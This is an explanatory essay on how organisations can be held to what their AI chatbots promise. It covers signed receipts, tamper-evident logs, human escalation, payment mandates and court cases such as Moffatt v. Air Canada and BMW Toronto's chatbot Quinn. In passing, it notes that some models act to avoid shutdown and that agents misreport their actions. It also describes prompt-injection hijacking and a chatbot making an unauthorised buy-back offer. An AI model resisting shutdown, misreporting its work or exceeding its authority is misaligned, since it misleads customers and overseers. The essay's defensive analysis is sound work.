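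If the promise was the agent's own, nobody can say with confidence whether the agent that owes the money still exists. The new system has the old agent's name and memory but not its weights. Arbel and colleagues would ask whether it pursues the same goals, which the customer cannot find out. The problem would be worse if the shop ran two successors, each with a full memory of the promise. Both would have an equal claim to be the old agent, but the customer would still be owed $400, not $800.

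The upgrade can still affect whether she gets paid on time. The new system needs permission to make refunds of that size, and either a record of the promise or a payment already scheduled. If its instructions cap refunds at $200, the shop shouldn't apply the cap to a promise that the old system had authority to make. Before switching models, a careful shop would give the new system a list of open promises and note which version made each one.

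The note matters if the customer disputes what happened, because staff may want to rerun the old version to see how it came to promise a refund. Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. A shop that rents its model from a developer usually can't preserve the weights itself, but it can keep the message, the instructions in force when its system wrote it, and the information the system had about the appliance.

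## Records of what was said and on what grounds

The shop could keep the message, the instructions and the information about the appliance and still deny on Saturday that its chatbot promised anything. The customer may have a screenshot, but anyone can edit a screenshot, and the shop can edit its own files just as easily, so each side has good reason to reject the other's evidence.

To hold a shop to what its chatbot said, a customer needs a record of the exact words, because "by Friday" and "usually by Friday" are different commitments. The record should show when the chatbot sent the message and to whom, since the shop may have changed its returns policy around that time. It should also identify the configuration that produced the message, the authority the shop had given the chatbot, and the evidence the chatbot had at the time.

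An agent's own account of what it said and on what grounds isn't good enough, because agents often misreport what they have done. The controlling software should write the record, copying each message and tool call as it happens.

### A log that reveals changes

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprint is a hash, like those that can identify an agent's configuration. Here are five entries from the shop's log, with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones often have 64):

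| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Content | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5d20 | Customer asks about her refund | 9ac4 |
| 102 | 9ac4 | Warehouse record: appliance arrived on 2 October | 17fe |
| 103 | 17fe | Payment tool: $400 scheduled for 9 October | b05a |
| 104 | b05a | Chatbot: "You will have your $400 refund by Friday." | c83b |
| 105 | c83b | Customer: "Thank you" | 62d9 |

Suppose the shop later changes "$400" to "$40" in entry 104. The altered entry has a new fingerprint, say 4e17, but entry 105 still contains the old one, c83b. An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

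The shop can hide the mismatch by putting 4e17 into entry 105. That changes entry 105's own fingerprint, so the shop must then correct every later entry in the same way. A computer could do this for a million short entries in seconds, and the rewritten log would show no mismatch. The chain therefore restrains a shop with full control of the log only when somebody else holds an old fingerprint. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who described this kind of linking in 1991, later founded a company that printed a fingerprint in the New York Times every week. A forger couldn't have altered an older document undetected without also altering the newspaper in every library. If a shop sent its latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, it couldn't secretly rewrite anything those fingerprints covered.

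None of this helps if the shop never logs the promise. The customer may be the only other person who knows an entry is missing, so she needs her own evidence of the promise.

### The customer's receipt

A signed receipt gives her that. The chatbot's system sends it with the promise, signed with the shop's private key. For the refund, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
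|---|---|---|
| Statement | "You will have your $400 refund by Friday." | The exact words |
| Meaning | A promise to pay $400 to the card used for order 58213 by midnight on Friday 9 October 2026 | What counts as keeping it |
| Conditions | None outstanding; ends if the customer accepts a replacement | Whether payment is due |
| Time | Monday 5 October 2026, 10:42, confirmed by an outside time-stamping service | Which policy applied |
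| Addressee | The holder of order 58213 | Who may claim |
| Promiser | The shop's registered name and company number | Who owes the money |
| Agent | Its lasting identifier, with fingerprints of its instructions and tools and the model's version | What to investigate |
| Authority | Refunds up to $500, under a credential valid that day | Whether the agent exceeded its limits |
| Grounds | Warehouse record of 2 October; returns policy, version 12; scheduled payment 7716 | What supported the message |
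| Conversation | A fingerprint of the whole exchange | The context of the words |
| Complaints | An office with the power to pay | Where to go on Saturday |
| Place in log | Entry 104, following fingerprint b05a | Whether the log still matches |
| Signature | Made with the shop's private key over all the fields above | Whether anyone has altered them |

If the customer changes $400 to $4,000, the signature no longer passes the check, and she can't make a new one without the private key. If the shop changes its log to $40, she still has the signed receipt for $400. The shop could sign a second receipt for $40 and accuse her of forging the first, but both signatures would pass the check, and she couldn't have made either. Only a log with $400 in entry 104 would produce the fingerprint that the outside body received on Monday.

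The shop might say that a thief had its key. Cryptography can't show whether that is true, but there is reason to doubt the shop if it first reports the theft on Saturday, after missing the payment. The customer can also make false claims. If she accepts a replacement on Wednesday, the shop should ask her to sign a release. Otherwise, she could present Monday's receipt and demand the money too.

The simplest thing a dishonest shop can do is send no receipt. The customer's software could warn her not to rely on unsigned promises, but the shop might then argue that anything unsigned was only conversation. Receipts would then leave some customers worse off, because shops would have a new excuse for ignoring what their chatbots wrote. A rule that the shop bears the consequences of a missing receipt would prevent this.

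A signature alone doesn't make the shop the promiser, but if the shop has announced that it will honour every promise signed with this key, the receipt shows the customer what the shop owes her.

### Keeping the promise without keeping the conversation

The customer may have explained that she needs the $400 for a hospital bill, which an auditor does not need to know to check the refund. The receipt leaves out such details, but context can affect whether a sentence counts as a promise. If she had asked the chatbot to draft a sample email from a helpful shop, the same sentence would have promised nothing. In a dispute, either side can therefore produce the full transcript, and the other can use the fingerprint of the conversation to check that it is complete and unaltered.

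The shared log can also hold fingerprints instead of the messages. Before computing each fingerprint, the software should add a long random number to the text, or a snooper could try every likely refund amount until one matched. When the shop no longer needs a message, it can delete the text and the random number. The chain remains intact, and the customer can still use her receipt if she kept it.

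A customer should also be able to check her own entry without seeing the rest of the log. Software can combine the fingerprints of all the entries in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one fingerprint remains, which goes to the outside body. With a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that hers is among them, and she learns practically nothing about other customers from them. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.

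### Why the system said it

The grounds on the receipt are records the system retrieved before it replied, but they may not be the reason for the reply. The model might have promised Friday because the warehouse had the appliance, or because customers who sound upset usually get a reassuring answer. The shop can also log any reasoning the model wrote out, but the game experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to why the model replied as it did.

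Staff could run the old configuration 100 times with the warehouse record and 100 times without it. If the system promised Friday 90 times in each set, the record probably had little influence. The test would show a tendency of the system, but not why it produced one particular message.

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, avoids the problem by asking whether a claim has a ground that other people can check, whatever led the model to make it. He proposes that in high-stakes domains, such as those affecting public debate, legal status, health or liberty, an AI system may flatly assert or deny something only if it can produce a certificate. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

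### No certificate, no flat statement

The rule adapts an idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematician may assert that something exists only after constructing it. For example, nobody has shown whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, so Brouwer would not assert even that it either does or doesn't. Jülich adopts only the demand that whoever makes an unqualified claim should show the grounds for it, not Brouwer's view of truth.

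A certificate contains the claim, the evidence that settles it, the assumptions and scope, the relevant dates and the sources. An auditor must be able to check it, and there must be a way to challenge it. It must also fit the case at hand, so a genuine report about a different contract doesn't count, however damning it is. The system may state one side of a question only if adequate certificates settle that side and not the other. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

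A system isn't allowed to hedge instead of giving grounds, because people may still take "It is likely that he did it" as a verdict. A confidence score isn't enough by itself either, since a system can be right in 95% of similar cases and still have no evidence for its claim in this one.

In Jülich's invented case, citizens ask a chatbot called Tooth Social whether a cabinet secretary named Brat Fable engaged in serious corruption when he leased out government oil reserves. The chatbot's declared standard requires proof that Fable held office and awarded the leases, that the terms were unusually favourable, that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and that he received it in exchange for the leases. An eligible institution, such as a congressional committee, must have made this last finding.

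At first, official records prove only that he held office and awarded the leases. The documents on the alleged payment are incomplete and put its value between $300,000 and $800,000. Nobody has properly valued the leases or shown that they are linked to the payment. The chatbot must answer "Undetermined" and list what is missing.

Then a committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony. It finds that Fable took the payment in exchange for favourable terms. The documents prove that he received the payment, narrow its value to between $760,000 and $840,000, and show that the leases were below market value. Even the lowest figure is above the $500,000 threshold, so the chatbot may now state that his conduct meets the declared standard for serious corruption. A citizen who accepts all this can still ask who chose $500,000 and why. The institution that set the threshold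 has to answer her, because the chatbot only applied it.

Denials are much harder to license. Proving that one alleged payment never happened wouldn't show that Fable took no others, so an innocent secretary could remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, and people might read that as a sign of guilt. Jülich suggests systems also assess specific allegations, each naming one act and one payment. A system could then deny an allegation by disproving any necessary part of it.

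Jülich also proves that good design alone can't eliminate "Undetermined" answers. A system that gave a certified yes or no to every question in its scope would be a procedure for deciding all those questions with the resources available. Where no such procedure exists, the designer must accept some "Undetermined" answers, issue verdicts without certificates, treat missing proof as disproof, or exclude the hard questions. A fall in the number of "Undetermined" answers may therefore mean that the operator has obtained better records, or only that it has quietly narrowed the scope.

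The certificate establishes that the cited evidence meets the declared standard, but not that the claim is true or the standard is fair. A committee's finding that cleared Fable might still qualify even if his friends controlled the committee. The software must also identify the claims in free prose before it can check them, a problem Jülich leaves unsolved. The check can miss insinuation and selective emphasis entirely.

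It is also unclear how many people would look at the certificates. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to verify an answer. He takes this as a reason to require the grounds before a system speaks, but it also suggests that the scheme would depend heavily on auditors and journalists.

Marsili divides an asserter's commitment into a duty to respond to challenges and accountability if the claim is false. The certificate helps with the duty to respond because it supplies grounds in advance, but it doesn't make anybody accountable. Jülich accepts this, and adds that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't supply grounds for it.

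Certificates are also of limited use for promises. A warehouse record could support the statement that the appliance arrived on 2 October, and a payment system entry could support the statement that $400 is scheduled for Friday. But no record available on Monday can prove that the money will arrive, so the customer relies on the shop's obligation to pay her. A refund would also hardly count as high-stakes under Jülich's rule.

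### Logging under the EU AI Act

Lawmakers took up record-keeping mainly out of concern for safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI, partly so that a regulator could trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. The European Union's AI Act requires similar logging, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act would cover a chatbot that screens job applicants, but not normally one that only handles refunds.

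*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require anyone to record the exact words sent to a person or give that person a signed copy.

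Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own names, to keep the logs they control. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the minimum period as six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. Deployers must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, but other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

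None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For those products, the European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

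Many systems already in use will stay exempt for longer, because a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The logs will mostly serve regulators and the companies themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 71* page explains that the Act requires records so that systems can be checked for compliance and monitored after sale. Articles 12 and 26 give a rejected job applicant no right to a copy of the log. She may do better by requesting her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Omnibus leaves in force. But the law often allows years for such claims, and if the log of a January rejection is deleted in July, she can't use it in a claim she brings in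 September.

Companies that keep logs may still be unable to produce them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. It also advises companies to demonstrate human oversight with a named reviewer who has authority to decide and a route for problems to reach that person, rather than with an organisational chart. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The refund receipt has a similar weakness if the complaints office it names can't authorise a payment, because the customer could prove what the chatbot wrote and still not get her $400.

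## Limits of authority and handover to a person

The customer would have less need for a complaints office if someone with the authority to pay her $400 had approved it before the chatbot promised it. Escalation means passing a request or statement from a machine to a person with the authority to decide on it. The machine proposes wording, and the person decides whether to adopt it.

When a person adopts an AI system's statement, it gains the kind of speaker that every theory of promising accepts. If a manager reads and signs a letter his assistant drafted, nobody needs to settle whether the assistant meant it. A shop that endorses its chatbot's promises in advance also takes on an obligation, but for sentences no one has read. Someone who adopts a sentence has read it and can say why he agreed to it, which partly answers Roy's complaint that nobody at the company ever had any reasons.

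### From draft to promise

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot promise refunds of up to $200, and the customer asks about her $400.

1. The shop writes down what the chatbot may promise: up to $200 per order, paid to the original card, for goods that the warehouse has logged as received. Ordinary software enforces this, because a model can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.
2. The chatbot drafts "You will have your $400 refund by Friday." Before the customer sees it, the software compares the amount with the limit and holds the message. She reads instead that the chatbot can't approve a refund of this size and that the refunds team will answer by three o'clock. The team must have agreed to that deadline, or the chatbot has made another empty commitment.
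3. The software sends the draft to Daniel, who can approve refunds of up to $1,000. It attaches the conversation, the warehouse record, the returns policy and the reason for the handover.
4. Daniel accepts the draft, changes it or refuses it. If he knows that the bank will take until Monday, he corrects the date. If three o'clock passes without a decision, the draft doesn't turn into a promise by default, and the software passes it to a colleague.
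5. The customer reads, "Daniel Reyes in our refunds team has approved your $400 refund. It will reach your card by Monday." The shop signs a receipt for those words and schedules the payment.

The chatbot has promised nothing. The shop owes the $400 because Daniel was acting for it. Daniel is answerable in a narrower sense, because the customer can ask him why he said Monday and he should have an answer.

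The weakest step is testing whether a promise exceeds the chatbot's limit. Software can easily tell that a $400 refund is over a $200 limit, but "Don't worry, you'll get everything back" promises the customer just as much without giving a figure. The shop could make the chatbot enter every promise in a form and have software write the sentence, though the chatbot could still say something reassuring elsewhere in its reply. The limit also has to apply to the whole order, because the chatbot might otherwise promise two refunds of $200. If an unauthorised promise still reaches the customer, the law decides whether the shop must keep it.

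The limit depends mostly on staff time. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, 80 of them above $200, and Daniel takes three minutes to review each of those 80, he needs four hours a day. If the limit were zero, reviewing all 1,000 would take 50 hours a day, and the shop would have to employ six or seven reviewers or allow only a few seconds for each refund.

### Signed mandates

An agent that shops for a customer needs her authority, just as the chatbot needs the shop's. New payment schemes record that authority in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or spend. Google has contributed one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in and paying. The alliance will review the protocol and develop it further. Kaushik, its chief technology officer, argues that today's payment systems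 are designed for a human at the checkout and offer little support for proving what an absent customer wanted.

AP2's primary specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes open mandates, which set limits on purchases the agent has yet to find, from closed ones, which authorise a particular purchase. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a customer's agent drafts open mandates for one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one named merchant, for at most $200, valid for an hour. The customer approves them on a screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Her approval produces a signature that covers the limits and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the mandates.

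She can then leave. When the agent finds the trainers at $199, the merchant signs the details of the sale. The agent signs closed mandates for that sale and presents them with the open ones. The merchant's software checks the items against the limits, and the payment companies' software checks the amount. At $220 the payment would fail. The merchant can also reject the agent's authority as unresolved and bring the customer back to approve the purchase herself.

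The designers assume in their documentation that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks a model, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. The limits cap how much a hijacked agent can spend, but it can still make bad purchases within them.

A merchant who receives valid mandates may conclude that the purchase falls within limits approved with the customer's own credential. AP2 also allows a version in which the merchant has only the agent provider's word that she consented. Neither version shows that she would have chosen these trainers, or that she read the screen before putting her thumb on it. The mandates also don't settle who bears any loss. According to AP2, they can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but the specification doesn't include rules for resolving disputes.

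Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a related protocol for online shopping, a business must also sign its prices and items so that the agent can prove what it was offered. A refund could use the same arrangement in reverse. The shop would sign an open mandate that let its chatbot promise up to $200, and the chatbot would attach the mandate to each promise. The customer's software would then detect that a $400 promise exceeded the limit and request Daniel's approval before the customer booked a holiday.

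### Quinn's offer

A 2026 case at a Canadian car dealership shows what can happen without such a check. Zack Giacomelli bought a used BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. When it developed serious faults, he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on CBC reporting, recounts that he got a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offering $27,162.79, the exact amount he still owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and the team would consider it, adding, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

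Giacomelli didn't know during the negotiation that Quinn was a chatbot, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5000 Extra for Used X3*. An employee noticed the mistake, and a sales representative called to withdraw the offer. The dealership's real figure was $20,000. After CBC contacted the dealership, it agreed to pay the $27,162.79 originally offered. (These sums are in Canadian dollars, while the headline's $5,000 is in US dollars.)

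The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that the dealership had never programmed Quinn to negotiate, only to pass on offers that staff had made. He said an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealership's offer. He also said that in future only staff would present buy-back offers, and customers would know when they were dealing with AI.

On this account, the dealership had a limit of authority, but nothing checked Quinn's messages against it. A cap on the amount might not have helped, since $27,162.79 is a believable price for a car. A better check would have required every offer to cite an entry for the same car and the same figure in a list of approved valuations. Quinn would have found no such entry, and the message would have been held for a person to review.

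The new rule puts a person between the machine and the customer for every offer. A salesman would probably notice that a "price" was a loan balance, though he could also read out a wrong figure that a colleague had given him. The rule doesn't cover anything else Quinn tells people, such as when a repair will be ready. The dealership reconsidered the withdrawn offer only when a national broadcaster called. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) puts the extra cost at about $7,000, and a customer without a reporter's help might not have got the deal.

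### A right to reach a person

Escalation often starts when a customer is tired of the chatbot and wants to talk to a person. A new California law gives these customers some help. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual U.S. revenue when they serve customers with a California account address. These businesses may not present a customer-service chatbot as human. During regular business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. They must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. Once she is connected, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes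 and her total wait under an hour.

The law has wide exceptions. The time limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, phone and water services that comply with the state's existing rules, and services that have a free version. "Good faith effort" means following commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a company can miss the 15-minute limit without breaking the law. If its customer service is open only on weekdays, a customer who finds on Saturday that her refund hasn't come may have to wait until Monday to ask about it.

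Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law. Customers can't sue under it, but they keep any rights they have under other laws. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest business covered, $5,000 is about 0.001% of annual revenue. If a court treated each of 1,000 ignored customers as a separate violation, the total could reach almost $10 million, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

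According to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026), a press release from his office, the original bill limited the wait for a human to five minutes, and customers deserved a human who could "help solve the problem". The enacted text requires a human who provides customer service, but that person doesn't need the power to solve anything. An employee who answers in ten minutes and can't issue refunds appears to satisfy it.

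Both the law's supporters and its opponents had interests at stake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* lists a district of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, as the bill's sponsor, and bankers and technology companies among the bill's opponents. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to what it called arbitrary time clocks and asked that companies remain free to let AI try first. Companies largely kept that freedom, because the duty starts only when the customer asks for a person.

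PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already responding by building handover into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This pricing makes it cheaper for a shop to hand a customer over, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to design chatbots that avoid handovers.

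European rules go further in some areas. A directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, gives consumers who deal with an online tool such as a chatbot the right to human intervention before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Where it permits these decisions because of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities have said that this review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. This is closer to what the refund customer needs than a right to be connected to a person, though a late refund would seldom be serious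 enough to qualify.

### Approval without checking

A reviewer with the authority to refuse may not look closely enough to use it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students were not professionals and had little at stake, but they had accurate gauges to check the aid against.

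Professionals under pressure can do worse. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 claims in two months. Software selected the claims, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine care. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's name on a refusal gave patients little reason to think a doctor had considered their case.

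The same thing happened without any AI during the American foreclosure crisis. An employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one for every minute he worked. In some, he swore that he personally knew facts he hadn't checked.

Adopting a statement binds the organisation and is supposed to mean that somebody has checked the statement. A careless signature can bind the organisation without any check. If Daniel approves the $400 refund without opening the file, the customer can hold the shop to it just as firmly, and she may never know or care that he didn't look. She has much more reason to care if, without opening the file, he refuses the refund or confirms that her appliance is safe to use, because she is then relying on judgment he hasn't exercised.

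In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He would require agencies to show in advance that a proposed form of oversight works. A shop could test its own oversight by giving reviewers 200 old refund drafts, 20 of them wrong, and counting how many of the 20 they stop.

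### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't properly check an AI system's output may still be blamed for its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a badly designed automated system, the nearest human takes the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company that built it.

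One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, yet many accounts blamed the operators. Her idea of a crumple zone also fits part of what followed Elaine Herzberg's death, when the human driver faced a criminal charge and prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. But investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so a person in a crumple zone can also be at fault. Elish's cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does.

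Daniel would be in this position if he had to clear 300 drafts a day, at a target of 90 seconds each, and heard from his manager whenever he refused too many. The shop could then say any mistake was his. BMW Toronto also attributed its chatbot's offer to an employee. Whether that is fair depends on whether the employee could have known what Quinn would do with the loan balance, and on who decided that Quinn's messages didn't need checking.

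### Making approval real

Showing the reviewer why the machine reached its conclusion can make the problem worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Daniel's screen should therefore show the warehouse record and leave out the chatbot's argument for the refund.

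Making reviewers think before they see the answer also helps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. They still followed some bad advice, but less often than people who were given a suggestion with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most. Daniel could enter the amount he thinks is due before the software shows him the draft. That would take longer, which is another reason to send him 80 refunds a day instead of 1,000.

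Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments by Wolfe and others, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into screeners' images. The shop could likewise add a few false drafts to Daniel's queue each day, for appliances that never arrived, and tell him at once when he approved one. The software would have to keep these drafts from reaching customers. Searching an image differs from reading a file, so the shop should measure whether this works for refunds.

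A second reviewer is justified when a mistake would be grave. For most uses of remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act will require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second reviewer adds little if they can see that the first has already agreed.

These measures protect Daniel from unfair blame only if the shop also records the conditions he worked under. The log should show what was on his screen, how long he had, how many drafts he had handled that day and what happened to reviewers who refused. If it shows that he had 20 seconds and no warehouse record, the customer can still hold the shop to the promise, and the shop should look for the fault in how it set up his job.

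## Liability of the organisation behind the system

If the shop's records show that it promised the customer $400 and the money still hasn't come, she may have to go to a court or tribunal. Courts and tribunals that have heard claims about chatbots' statements have mostly applied rules made for shop assistants, brochures and ordinary websites. Her claim is against the organisation, so she doesn't have to show that a chatbot can make promises. She does need a legal ground, which affects whether she gets what the chatbot promised or only what she lost by believing it.

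### Four grounds for a claim

The choice of legal ground matters most when the customer had no right to a refund before the chatbot offered one. Suppose her appliance works but she no longer wants it, and the shop's returns period ended last week. The chatbot tells her she can still send it back and will have her $400 by Friday. She spends $30 on postage and pays a $150 non-refundable deposit on a holiday. The shop then refuses to pay.

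| Ground | What she has to prove | What she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop promised the refund through its chatbot, and she accepted | The $400 |
| Reliance on a promise | The shop should have expected her to act on the promise, she did, and letting the shop withdraw it would be unjust | The $400, or only the $180 she spent |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The shop owed her a duty of care, carelessly told her something untrue, and caused her a loss because she reasonably believed it | The $180, and her appliance back |
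| Consumer law | The shop misled consumers in a way likely to affect their decisions | Often only an order or fine against the shop, sometimes money for her |

Only a contract claim reliably gives her what the chatbot promised. Courts in England and the United States also require her to have given something in exchange, which here was the appliance. If she had sent it back before the chatbot made its promise, she would have given nothing for that promise, and the claim could fail.

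American courts can sometimes enforce such a promise anyway because she relied on it, though they may limit the award to what justice requires. Lawyers call this argument promissory estoppel, and English courts generally allow it only as a defence. It might help her keep a refund that the shop wanted back, but it wouldn't help her sue for one she never received.

Misrepresentation usually concerns facts, so a prediction that money will arrive on Friday doesn't usually qualify just because the money never comes. "We accept late returns" was false when the chatbot wrote it, and "Your refund has been issued" is false if nobody has issued the refund. The false action claims that *Empty Commitments* counted are therefore easier to sue over as misrepresentation than empty promises are.

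### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. The following February, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a settlement.

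In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another, so the tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

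Air Canada lost partly because it prepared its case badly. It cited terms in its tariff without producing them. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, but the airline had given no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how the chatbot was built or tested. A company that could prove careful testing, or produce a clear contractual term, might do better.

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, as is usual in misrepresentation cases. It calculated that two bereavement fares, with taxes and charges, would have cost $979.48, and awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between that and the fares paid. The airline would have refunded the same amount if it had honoured the chatbot's answer.

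The loss caused by a wrong answer can differ from the value of what the answer promised. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare, so with a correct answer Moffatt might have stayed home and kept the whole $1,630.36. The two amounts were equal in this case because the tribunal treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

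### The promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose Chinese chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

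The court dismissed his claim. Some accounts date the judgment to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites the court's announcement of 29 December. The full judgment was not yet public when the lawyers wrote in February, so outsiders had to rely on summaries.

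*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the court's four reasons for holding that the promise did not bind anyone. The reasons concern the declaration of intent, which in Chinese law is an expression of will meant to have legal effect, such as an offer.

- An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't make such a declaration itself, or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
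- The company hadn't used the model as a tool to set or communicate an intention of its own.
- Neither general opinion nor business practice yet made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

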